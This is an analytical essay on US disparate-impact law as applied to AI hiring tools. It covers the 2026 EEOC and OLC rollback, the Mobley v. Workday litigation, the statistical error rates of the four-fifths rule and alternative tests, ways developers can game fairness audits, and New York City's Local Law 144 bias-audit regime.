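On 1 July 2026 a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited both intentional discrimination and practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities because of race or another protected characteristic. They object that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and that the Office cites no evidence that liability leads employers to make decisions by race. They also describe disparate-impact law as one of the few legal protections that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

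The officials' argument is strongest on the text that Congress added in 1991. That text put the three-step case into the statute, including the requirement that a practice be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The requirement doesn't mention intent, and the employer has to prove that its practice meets it. *Wards Cove* had left the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff, and the Office acknowledges that Congress overrode that part of the decision. A presumption that most tests are job-related would return much of that burden to the plaintiff.

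Congress also said it was restoring the meaning that "business necessity" had in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. On alternatives, the statute refers to the law as it existed on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Office nevertheless quotes *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account. That passage repeats one from the older *Watson* decision, but only four justices endorsed it there.

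The Office has a stronger argument about causation, because the statute does require plaintiffs to identify a particular practice. But Congress made an exception that could matter a great deal for AI. If a plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

The Office replies that courts should choose a reading that avoids a conflict with the Constitution if the text allows one. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, although Congress had amended that section to prohibit certain discriminatory results. The former officials object that *Callais* was about drawing congressional districts by race, which has little in common with hiring.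 Even so, the decision shows that the present Court is willing to narrow a statute about results in this way. The former officials' reading fits Title VII as Congress wrote it better than the Office's does, but the Court may be more likely to adopt the Office's.

### The legal position in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, but Congress has not repealed it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact theory from civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The removal had a large effect because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private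 individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations.

Employment is different. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't amend Title VII or bind the courts, as Husch Blackwell point out, and rejected applicants can still sue. State and local agencies can also enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter.

The 1978 Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, have been partly withdrawn. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring and succeeded one of the four agencies that adopted the Guidelines, removed them from its regulations through an interim rule that took effect on 31 July. It still requires federal agencies to use job-related selection procedures. NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* describes the change's practical impact on private employers as limited.

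The EEOC plans to go further and rescind its own version. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists target dates of November 2026 for a final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. The agency sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The review was under way in October, and there was no news of a final rule by early December. A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements. In October the EEOC also voted to rescind more specific advice, its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

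Withdrawing the Guidelines could leave employers worse off in one respect. The Guidelines set out how to conduct a validity study that courts would generally accept as proof of business necessity. Without them, an employer would still have to justify a test with an adverse impact if an applicant sued, but would no longer have an official method for doing so. Courts might continue to follow the old method, since decades of case law rest on it.

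### A live case about AI screening

*Mobley v. Workday* will test much of this. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. According to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Derek Mobley alleges that he submitted more than 100 applications through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court allowed this because the employers had plausibly delegated some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their agent.

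Mobley and three other plaintiffs are pursuing disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, reasoning that they shared a central question, whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on people of that age. Workday later argued that federal age-discrimination law gives job applicants no right to bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeal courts have agreed. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. If courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view of Title VII, the race claim would be much harder to win, but the age claim could continue because the Office expressly left age claims out of its opinion.

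On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post that quotes and links to the filings, gives the company's main arguments. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. It also says the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A hearing on the class request is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

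Workday's argument is about what counts as the "particular practice". If the software ranks people similarly for every customer, one comparison of selection rates could cover thousands of employers. If each customer's settings change the ranking substantially, a combined comparison would mix many practices, and any gap it showed might not describe any of them. Someone could settle this by running the same applications through many configurations, but they would need access to the system.

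Applicants may struggle to get that kind of evidence. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that on 1 June the judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. A company can measure the gap and keep the result from rejected applicants, who know only about their own rejections. National Law Review advises employers to conduct such analysis through their lawyers so that it can stay confidential. A legal inquiry that begins with a disparity depends on someone outside the company being able to see it.

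### Does liability for outcomes lead to decisions by group?

Much of the dispute depends on the factual question of how employers respond to disparate-impact liability. If they mainly hire to meet a quota, the Office is right that the law causes some of the discrimination it was meant to prevent. If they mostly drop useless tests, the law is working as its supporters intended.

The Office's opinion contains an argument about incentives and a prominent example, New Haven, but no data on how often employers behave this way. The dispute over workforce statistics has the same gap. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers list their staff by race and sex. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) quotes Lucas as saying the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination". Former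 Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency needs the reports to find discrimination.

To measure the effect, researchers would have to distinguish between employers' responses that produce similar numbers. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 might validate its test and keep it, replace it with a better one, recruit more widely, or favour weaker candidates from one group. The last three could all raise the ratio to 0.80, but only favouring weaker candidates is clearly what the Office fears. One sign of it would be an unusual number of employers just above 0.80, combined with lower job performance among the last people hired from the favoured group. Researchers could also compare employers before and after the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, particularly in states without a strong law of their own.

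Developers who rebuild a model until its selection rates pass the test are paying attention to race and sex, although the finished model may apply the same rule to every applicant. More data can't settle whether that counts as discrimination, because the question is legal and moral.

The majority in *Ricci* said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing whichever of two equally accurate models has the smaller racial gap, before release, seems to fit that description. But the Office holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which could make the same choice unlawful. This view is in tension with the Office's position on alternatives, which would let a court infer a bad motive when an employer refuses an equally good practice with a smaller racial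 gap. An employer who accepts the alternative because of the smaller gap has made a decision with race in mind.

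## How often fixed thresholds give the wrong answer

Luck alone produces some gap between groups in almost any set of hiring decisions, so a useful cutoff would pick out the gaps that luck can't easily explain. A false alarm occurs when an employer fails the test even though the groups have the same underlying chance of selection. A missed detection occurs when the employer passes even though their chances differ. Even a cutoff that avoided both errors wouldn't show whether a real difference was justified.

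### Equal chances, unequal results

Take an employer with *n* applicants from each of two groups, all with the same chance *p* of selection. The two observed rates will rarely match exactly. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of their ratio, because it follows a bell curve more closely than the ratio itself. Here the logarithm averages about zero, and its standard error is approximately

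SE = √[(1 − p)/(np) + (1 − p)/(np)] = √[2(1 − p)/(np)]

If *p* is 30% and *n* is 50, the standard error is √(1.4 ÷ 15), or about 0.31. The four-fifths rule flags a group when the logarithm is below ln 0.80, which is −0.223. This is 0.73 standard errors below zero, and about 23% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the rule flags a given group about 23% of the time even though nobody has treated its members any worse. With 500 applicants in each group, the standard error falls to 0.097 and the false-alarm rate to about 1%.

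The employer's own risk of failing is higher, because the rule compares any group that did worse with the group that did best. With two groups of 50, the employer fails against one or the other about 47% of the time. This rises to about 75% with three such groups and about 95% with five.

Two articles in *Management Science* examined these errors in 1979, the year after the agencies adopted the rule. Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculated both kinds of error for a range of pass rates and found that both could be large. A later review, *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), summarises the result as a false-alarm rate that often exceeds the conventional 5%, without a dramatic reduction in missed detections. Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* gave a method for computing the exact probabilities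 when an employer decides in advance how many people to select, as is usual in hiring. A place that goes to one group is then unavailable to the other, so chance raises one group's selection rate while lowering the other's.

### One hire either way

Even with a large pool of applicants, one hire can change the result of the four-fifths rule if the employer hires few people from one group. *Statistical Evidence in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (1986) describes a case against Monsanto in which 11 of 684 applicants were Mexican-American. The company hired 56 people, one of them Mexican-American. That was 9.1% of the Mexican-American applicants and 8.2% of the others, so Monsanto satisfied the rule. It would have failed if it had hired no Mexican-American applicants, and also if it had hired two, because it would then have hired everyone else at less than half the Mexican-American rate.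 The appeal court thought the numbers were too small to compel any conclusion.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who put applicants through two successive hurdles. In the first set of simulations, the groups did equally well on average at both. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, the four-fifths rule still signalled adverse impact 10% to 35% of the time when 30% or 10% of candidates passed the hurdles. False alarms were especially common when employers hired fewer than 50 people.

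Their second set used realistic differences between ethnic groups. Employers who gave a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview failed the rule about 75% of the time. These failures reflected real differences in scores, so they weren't false alarms in the statistical sense, but an employer could not tell from the ratio alone whether its failure was a false alarm.

When numbers are small, regulators can imagine that the employer had hired one fewer person from the majority and one more from the minority, and disregard a failure that this swap would reverse. *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test* (De Corte and Lievens, 2005) gives an exact calculation that can be used to show how much the swap helps. In its example, 240 majority and 60 minority candidates take a test, and the 30 highest scorers win places. If five minority candidates succeed, the ratio of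 minority to majority selection rates is exactly 0.80 and the employer passes. If four succeed, the ratio is 0.62, and no value between the two is possible.

The table shows how often each rule would flag the minority group. The columns differ in how many standard deviations the minority's average score is below the majority's.

| Rule | Minority hires that trigger it | No difference | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
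|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths | 4 or fewer | 24.2% | 53.2% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Four-fifths after the swap | 3 or fewer | 11.0% | 32.1% | 73.2% | 98.8% |
| Fisher's exact test at 5% | 2 or fewer | 3.7% | 14.6% | 49.5% | 94.0% |

The swap more than halves the false alarms but also increases the number of real differences missed. Fisher's exact test produces even fewer false alarms and misses even more real differences. If the scores differ by half a standard deviation, it misses the disparity about half the time.

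In some applicant pools, a significance test can't detect discrimination against a minority. De Corte and Lievens found that if 500 people apply, 50 of them from the minority, and the employer hires 25, no shortfall of minority hires is significant at the 5% level. The employer could reject all 50 minority applicants and still pass, because a random draw would leave them all out about 7% of the time.

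### What each test misses

The legal scholar Elaine Shoben called the four-fifths rule "ill-conceived" in 1978 and, as Cascio and Aguinis recount, wanted to replace it with a significance test. At the 5% level, such a test wrongly flags a given group about 2.5% of the time, whatever the sample size. But it limits false alarms by requiring more evidence than most small employers can produce, as the agencies objected in 1978.

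The middle columns show how often each of the two tests detects a disparity when the true selection rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70. The last column shows how often the four-fifths rule flags a given group when both true rates are 30%.

| Applicants in each group | Four-fifths rule detects it | Significance test detects it | Four-fifths false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 18% | 23% |
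| 100 | 71% | 31% | 15% |
| 200 | 78% | 54% | 7% |
| 500 | 89% | 90% | 1% |

Whether a failed test is likely to reflect a real disparity also depends on how common real disparities are. Suppose 1,000 employers each have 50 applicants from each of two groups. At 200 of them, one group's true selection rate is 0.70 times the other's, and at the remaining 800 the rates are equal. The four-fifths rule would flag that group at about 130 of the 200 and about 186 of the 800, so most of the flags would be false. With 500 applicants from each group, about 177 flags would be correct and eight would be false.

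More data helps less when the true ratio is close to the cutoff. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80, the rule flags the employer about half the time at any sample size.

According to the 2023 review, Morris and Lobsenz (2000) compared a test based on the difference between selection rates with one based on the logarithm of their ratio. They similarly concluded that both had low power, or chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% level. They suggested accepting weaker evidence, or testing only for harm to one particular group. A one-sided test at the 10% level would do both. With 100 applicants in each group and the same true rates of 30% and 21%, it would raise the power from 31% to about 57%, but also raise the false-alarm rate for that group from 2.5% to 10%. Those who follow the 5% convention decide whether to accept this trade-off without comparing the harm of investigating an innocent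 employer with the harm of missing a guilty one.

### The same gap counted two ways

Even without sampling error, the result of a fixed-ratio test depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with 0.81. Yet if each had hired Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, the first would have hired five more per 1,000 Black applicants and the second 170 more.

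Counting rejections reverses both verdicts. The first employer rejects 98% of white applicants and 98.5% of Black applicants, which is practically the same. The second rejects 10% and 27%, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. In US housing cases, where lawyers usually count the people a policy harms, the rule of thumb is that a ratio of 1.25 or more indicates a disparate impact, so only the second employer would fail.

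The figure of 1.25 looks like the four-fifths rule turned upside down, since 1 ÷ 0.80 is 1.25, but the two rules are not equivalent. If the better-treated group has a selection rate of *Q*, an employer exactly at the four-fifths limit selects 0.8*Q* of the other group. The ratio of rejection rates is then

(1 − 0.8Q) ÷ (1 − Q)

This equals 1.25 only when *Q* is 5/9, or about 56%. The four-fifths rule is stricter for more selective employers, and the rejection rule is stricter for less selective ones.

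It's sometimes unclear which outcome an analyst should count. IPMA-HR, an association for public-sector personnel staff, gives the example of a layoff in which an employer keeps 80% of its older workers and 90% of its younger ones. The ratio of the retention rates is 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the employer has dismissed older workers at twice the rate of younger ones (20% compared with 10%).

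The choice matters in the dispute over the Boston police hair tests. Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, treats the result as a 1% difference and argues that courts should require a gap to be practically significant before an employer has to defend itself. She worries that companies will otherwise have to spend heavily on investigating small deviations. The same result is also a ratio of more than four to one in failure rates. Comparing failures seems reasonable here, since nearly everyone passed and failing could end a career. But a ratio of failure rates can exaggerate too. The 1986 article points out that failure rates of 4% and 1% give the same four-to-one ratio as the 57% and 13% considered in *Davis v. Washington*, but much less reason to suspect systematic exclusion.

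A gap in percentage points avoids the problem of which outcome to count. For Raghavan and Kim's second employer, the gap is 17 points whether one compares hiring rates or rejection rates. But it makes a large relative disadvantage look small when hiring rates are low. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is one point, even though members of the second group have half the chance of being hired.

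Selectivity also affects how much data a significance test needs. Raghavan and Kim note that it takes less data to distinguish selection rates of 0.1% and 5.1% than rates of 50% and 55%, although both gaps are five points. By the usual approximation, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs about ten times as many applicants for the second pair, because results vary most when the chance of selection is near one half.

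### Very large samples

With enough applicants, a significance test will flag even a trivial difference. Raghavan and Kim point out that real data contain small, idiosyncratic biases, which may not deserve legal action.

An employer has little control over how many people apply, but someone testing a hiring model can choose the sample size by deciding how many invented applications to submit. The table gives the results for a model that selects 30% of one group and 29% of another, a ratio of 0.97.

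| Applications from each group | Chance that the second group fails the four-fifths rule | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 5% |
| 500 | 3% | 6% |
| 5,000 | less than 0.1% | 19% |
| 50,000 | less than 0.1% | 93% |
| 500,000 | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

The model is the same in every row. A tester using a significance test will probably report no evidence of bias with 500 applications, but will probably report bias with 50,000. The four-fifths rule errs in the opposite direction, since the model is most likely to fail it when the sample is smallest. A law or contract that requires a model to pass "a test of statistical significance" therefore leaves the result largely to whoever picks the number of applications, even if they pick it in good faith.

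More queries also don't always provide more evidence. Suppose a tester submits 25 résumés under two names, and the effect of the name varies from résumé to résumé with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. As an estimate of the effect for résumés in general, the average over those 25 has a standard error of at least 10 ÷ √25, or two points. Submitting each résumé a thousand times would measure very precisely how the model treats those 25, but the standard error for résumés in general would still be at least two points. Counting the result as 25,000 independent pairs repeats the mistake of treating applicants hired in batches as separate decisions. To learn more about résumés in general, the tester needs more résumés, preferably for more kinds of job.

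### Reporting a range

Morris and Lobsenz's main proposal was to report the ratio with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value. With the logarithm of the observed ratio *r*, the interval runs between

exp(ln r − 1.96 × SE) and exp(ln r + 1.96 × SE)

where SE = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)], and each *p* is now an observed selection rate.

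This clearly improves the assessment of the two employers that the four-fifths rule and the z-test judged differently. At the small one (60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women), the ratio of 0.70 has an interval from 0.45 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. At the large one (600 of 2,000 men and 255 of 1,000 women), the ratio of 0.85 has an interval from 0.75 to 0.96, which is good evidence that women are at some disadvantage, but not that the ratio is below four-fifths.

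When an interval includes the cutoff, as both of these do, whether the employer should pass depends on who has the burden of proof. Both employers should pass if the accuser has to show that the true ratio is below 0.80, and both should fail if the employer has to show that it is at least 0.80.

With few people, the result can also depend on how the interval is calculated. The 2023 review compared Black and white household incomes in all 50 states, across five income ranges and six levels of confidence. In 21 of the 1,500 comparisons, the interval based on the logarithm of the ratio indicated a disparity while the one based on the difference did not. All 21 involved samples of about 50 people or fewer. The review still recommends the logarithm for samples that small, because the interval calculated directly from the ratio is erratic at that size.

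### Requiring both size and significance

Kaye, in *Improving legal statistics*, reports that Paul Meier, Jerome Sacks and Sandy Zabell proposed that a prima facie case require both significance at the 5% level and a ratio below four-fifths. Roth and colleagues found that adding a significance test to the four-fifths rule eliminated many of its false alarms.

For selection rates around 30%, the significance requirement is harder to meet than the ratio when each group has fewer than about 360 applicants, so in small samples the joint rule misses nearly everything that a significance test alone would miss. Above that number, the ratio is harder to meet, and the rule does not flag trivial gaps however much data there is. The rule therefore works well for large tests of software but badly for small employers. Like the ratio, it also depends on how selective the process is.

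In 2020 the office that policed federal contractors tried to account for selectivity by measuring the size of a gap in two ways. Once a gap was statistically significant, the office was "likely" to act if the ratio was between 0.70 and 0.80, and "very likely" to act if it was lower. It was also likely to act on a gap of two to five percentage points, and very likely to act on a larger one. The two measures conflict for both of Raghavan and Kim's employers. The first has a ratio of 0.75, which makes action likely, but a gap of only half a percentage point. The second has an acceptable ratio but a gap of 17 points. The office kept the discretion to consider the circumstances of each case, which is sensible for an enforcement agency but gives a developer no definite target.

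*Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact* proposes a different baseline, such as the percentage of the variation in outcomes that group membership explains. If this percentage is small, a court would disregard the gap even if it is statistically significant. For selection rates of 90% and 73% in groups of equal size, group membership explains about 5% of the variation. For failure rates of 1.3% and 0.3%, like those in Boston, it would explain only about 0.3%. The measure protects employers from lawsuits over trivial differences, but it also makes almost any disparity in a rare outcome look trivial, including one that leads to people losing their jobs.

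### Margins fixed in advance

A significance test assumes there is no gap, and a tester who collects little data will usually fail to reject that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes that the gap is too large. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap small enough to ignore, and the system passes only if the data rule out a gap as large as the margin in either direction. In the usual version, at the 5% level, a 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin.

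For the model that selects 30% of one group and 29% of the other, a typical interval from 5,000 applications per group would run from −0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. With a margin of two points, the model wouldn't pass, because the tester hasn't ruled out a gap of that size. With 50,000 applications per group, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 points and the model would pass, although a significance test on the same data would usually flag it. More data therefore helps a model whose gap is within the margin, and a tester can't obtain a pass by collecting too little. The method suits AI systems well, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models.

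Equivalence tests suit small employers much less well. If the ratio of selection rates must be shown to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, and both groups have a true selection rate of 30%, an employer needs about 800 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of passing. An employer with 100 from each would fail even if the observed rates were identical. An agency that used equivalence tests to decide whom to investigate would have to investigate nearly every small firm.

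The tester must still choose the margin and whether to express it as a ratio or in percentage points. A three-point margin would allow a model that selects 2% of one group to reject everyone in the other, though the same margin may look strict for a model that selects 30% of applicants. A narrower margin also requires much more data. If both true selection rates are 30%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 9,000 applications from each group for a two-point margin and about 36,000 for a one-point margin.

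Fixing the margin before the test prevents the tester from choosing one that fits the result, but it doesn't make the margin right. With enough applications, a tester could reliably pass a model with a true gap of 1.9 points and fail one with a gap of 2.1, even though the two models would treat applicants almost identically.

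## What happens when the tested party aims at the test

A developer whose model has a gap of 2.1 points, just outside a two-point margin, has a strong reason to get the figure down to 1.9. It could improve the model or change how it measures the gap, and either would produce the same number on the certificate.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in the 1970s, while advising the Bank of England. The relationship between the money supply and the rest of the economy had seemed fairly stable until policymakers began to rely on it. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

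A ratio near 1 between two groups' selection rates is some evidence that a hiring model doesn't disadvantage either group. The evidence is weaker if the developer chose the model or the test applicants because that choice gave a ratio near 1, which a developer can do without being dishonest.

### Picking the best of ten

Suppose a developer builds ten hiring models, each of which would select 40% of men and 30% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.75. It tests each model on a fresh sample of 200 men and 200 women. By chance, about three of the ten will score 0.80 or higher, and the best score will typically be about 0.93. The developer may release the best-scoring model in good faith, but it will still select women at three-quarters of the men's rate. Testing all ten models on the same people would make their scores rise and fall together, which would reduce how much the best score overstates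 the true ratio but would not eliminate the problem.

Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall named this problem "D-hacking", short for discrimination-hacking, in 2024. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers keep trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to auditors who select the data or models with the most attractive results. A developer can also do this by accident.

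This is awkward for people who want firms to search for less discriminatory models, because the search creates the exaggeration. The solution is to test the chosen model again on people whose data weren't used to choose it. In the example, the model would fail a test on a new sample of the same size about two times in three.

### Better numbers for the same model

Raghavan and Kim describe several ways a firm's choices can improve its test result without making the model any fairer. They infer these from how the tests work and don't report cases of firms caught gaming them. Firms have to make most of these choices anyway, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a firm chose in good faith.

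A firm testing a model before release has to guess who will apply. Suppose a model selects 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their race. If half of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants are qualified, it will select 35% of the white applicants and 25% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.71. In a test set where 45% of the Black applicants are qualified, the ratio is 0.93. The test set and the actual applicant pool could have the same proportion of Black people, so an auditor who checked only the test set's racial makeup would not notice the difference.

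Sometimes it's unclear who counts as an applicant. Some recruitment platforms search their members' profiles and recommend the best matches, so nobody has applied. Suppose a platform with 10,000 male and 10,000 female members recommends 140 men and 60 women for engineering jobs. Among all members, the ratio of the women's recommendation rate to the men's is 0.43. But if 2,000 of the men and 1,000 of the women work in engineering, the ratio among engineers is 0.86. The second comparison seems more sensible if the jobs really need engineers, and less so if the platform is bad at recognising women's engineering experience.

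A firm also chooses the score an applicant needs to pass. The table is calculated assuming that men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

| Cutoff | Men above it | Women above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 85% | 0.94 |
| Median score of all applicants | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Strict | 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 |
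| Very strict | 2% | 1.1% | 0.53 |

A firm that uses the lenient cutoff for an early screen will pass the four-fifths rule comfortably. But if recruiters then work down the ranked list from the top until they fill the vacancies, they are in effect using one of the strict cutoffs. The early screen admits nearly everyone, but its ratio is a misleading guide to the ranking's later effect.

A firm that expects a significance test also gains from testing fewer people, since a real disparity will often not be statistically significant in a small sample.

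### Balanced groups and unbalanced subgroups

A model can also treat men and women equally overall, and Black and white applicants equally overall, while treating Black women much worse than Black men. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. In their example, a model accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. A less extreme version might look like this:

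| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The ratio is 1.0 by sex and 1.0 by race, but Black women and white men are selected at only 0.60 times the rate of Black men and white women. Despite the name, a developer could easily produce this result unintentionally by adjusting a model until the totals balance without checking the subgroups.

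An analyst can respond by checking the subgroups, but their number grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can define 59,048 groups, most with too few people for a reliable comparison. Kearns and colleagues proposed training a second model to search for the subgroup with the worst disparity. They showed that no efficient method can be expected to find it in every case, though standard learning methods often do well in practice. They also weighted each disparity by the size of the subgroup, so that chance results in tiny groups wouldn't dominate the search. This weighting is statistically reasonable, but it gives small minorities the least protection.

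### Scoring each group separately

The most direct way to equalise selection rates is to adjust scores by group. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred jobseekers to employers, did this openly with its General Aptitude Test Battery. It reported how each person ranked among test-takers of the same racial or ethnic group, a practice known as within-group norming or race-norming.

Suppose two groups' scores have the same spread, but their averages differ by half a standard deviation. A score at the 50th percentile of the higher-scoring group is at about the 69th percentile of the other. An employer that takes everyone above the 60th percentile of their own group will select 40% of each, so the ratio of the selection rates is exactly 1. But it will reject people with that score if they belong to the higher-scoring group and accept them if they belong to the other.

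Score adjustment wasn't an attempt to deceive anyone. A National Academy of Sciences committee supported it in 1989, partly because an imperfect test wrongly rejects a larger share of the capable people in a lower-scoring group. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibited employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act also wrote the three-step disparate-impact case into statute, so employers still had to justify disparities but could no longer adjust scores, which was the easiest way to eliminate them.

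The ban affects how developers build models. According to Raghavan and Kim, many techniques for enforcing a ratio use each applicant's group as an input, and developers mostly avoid them for fear that a court would consider them discriminatory. Other techniques use group membership during training but not when the model assesses an applicant. Some scholars think these could avoid the legal problem, but firms have been slow to adopt them.

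Training a model to narrow a gap between groups can harm some members of the group it is meant to help. In 2018, Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley showed this with artificial hiring data that included hair length, which had nothing to do with the job. A model that couldn't use applicants' sex narrowed the gap between men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair, which helped some long-haired men and harmed some short-haired women.

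An employer can also revise individual decisions until the totals pass the test. Jaikes and Rodriguez, in *An analysis of the properties of a potential replacement*, allege that firms planning layoffs do this by moving people on or off the list, or by negotiating separate departures for some of them. If employers swap names by race or sex to reach a number, they are doing what opponents of disparate-impact liability fear. But the article's evidence is mainly consultants' advertising and a law firm's 2008 advice that involving a lawyer could help keep any reconsideration confidential. This shows there was a market for checking layoffs in advance, and such checks could also lead an employer to find and correct a bad decision.

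The article proposes raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. This seems unlikely to help much, because an employer that can adjust a list to reach 0.80 can usually adjust it to reach 0.90. Meanwhile, more employers that adjusted nothing would fail by chance.

### New York's law without a pass mark

New York City provides the main real-world evidence of how employers respond when they have to measure these ratios. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and what characteristics it will assess. Candidates can ask for an alternative process, but the employer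 generally doesn't have to provide one.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates the same ratio as under the four-fifths rule, separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. Checking the combinations addresses the simplest kind of fairness gerrymandering. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median for all applicants. In the bell-curve example, the ratio of these shares would be 0.82, even if the employer interviewed only the top few per cent, where the ratio was 0.53.

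The city's rules include a sample audit of 2,571 people. Every ratio for sex alone or race alone is at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, because the tool selected seven of the 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women are about 0.7%, so an auditor could omit them, and the remaining ratios would all be above 0.80. The exemption prevents one unlucky decision from making an employer look bad, but it also means that an audit may not show how the tool treats small groups.

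Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply in full. The law itself therefore gives employers little reason to manipulate the ratio. But federal and other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in court, so employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them.

### Who published, and what

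For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as if they were applying for jobs. The students searched in late 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed the notice to applicants or put the audit where the students couldn't find it. An employer also decides for itself whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. An outsider can't tell whether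 a missing audit is a violation, which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their enquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

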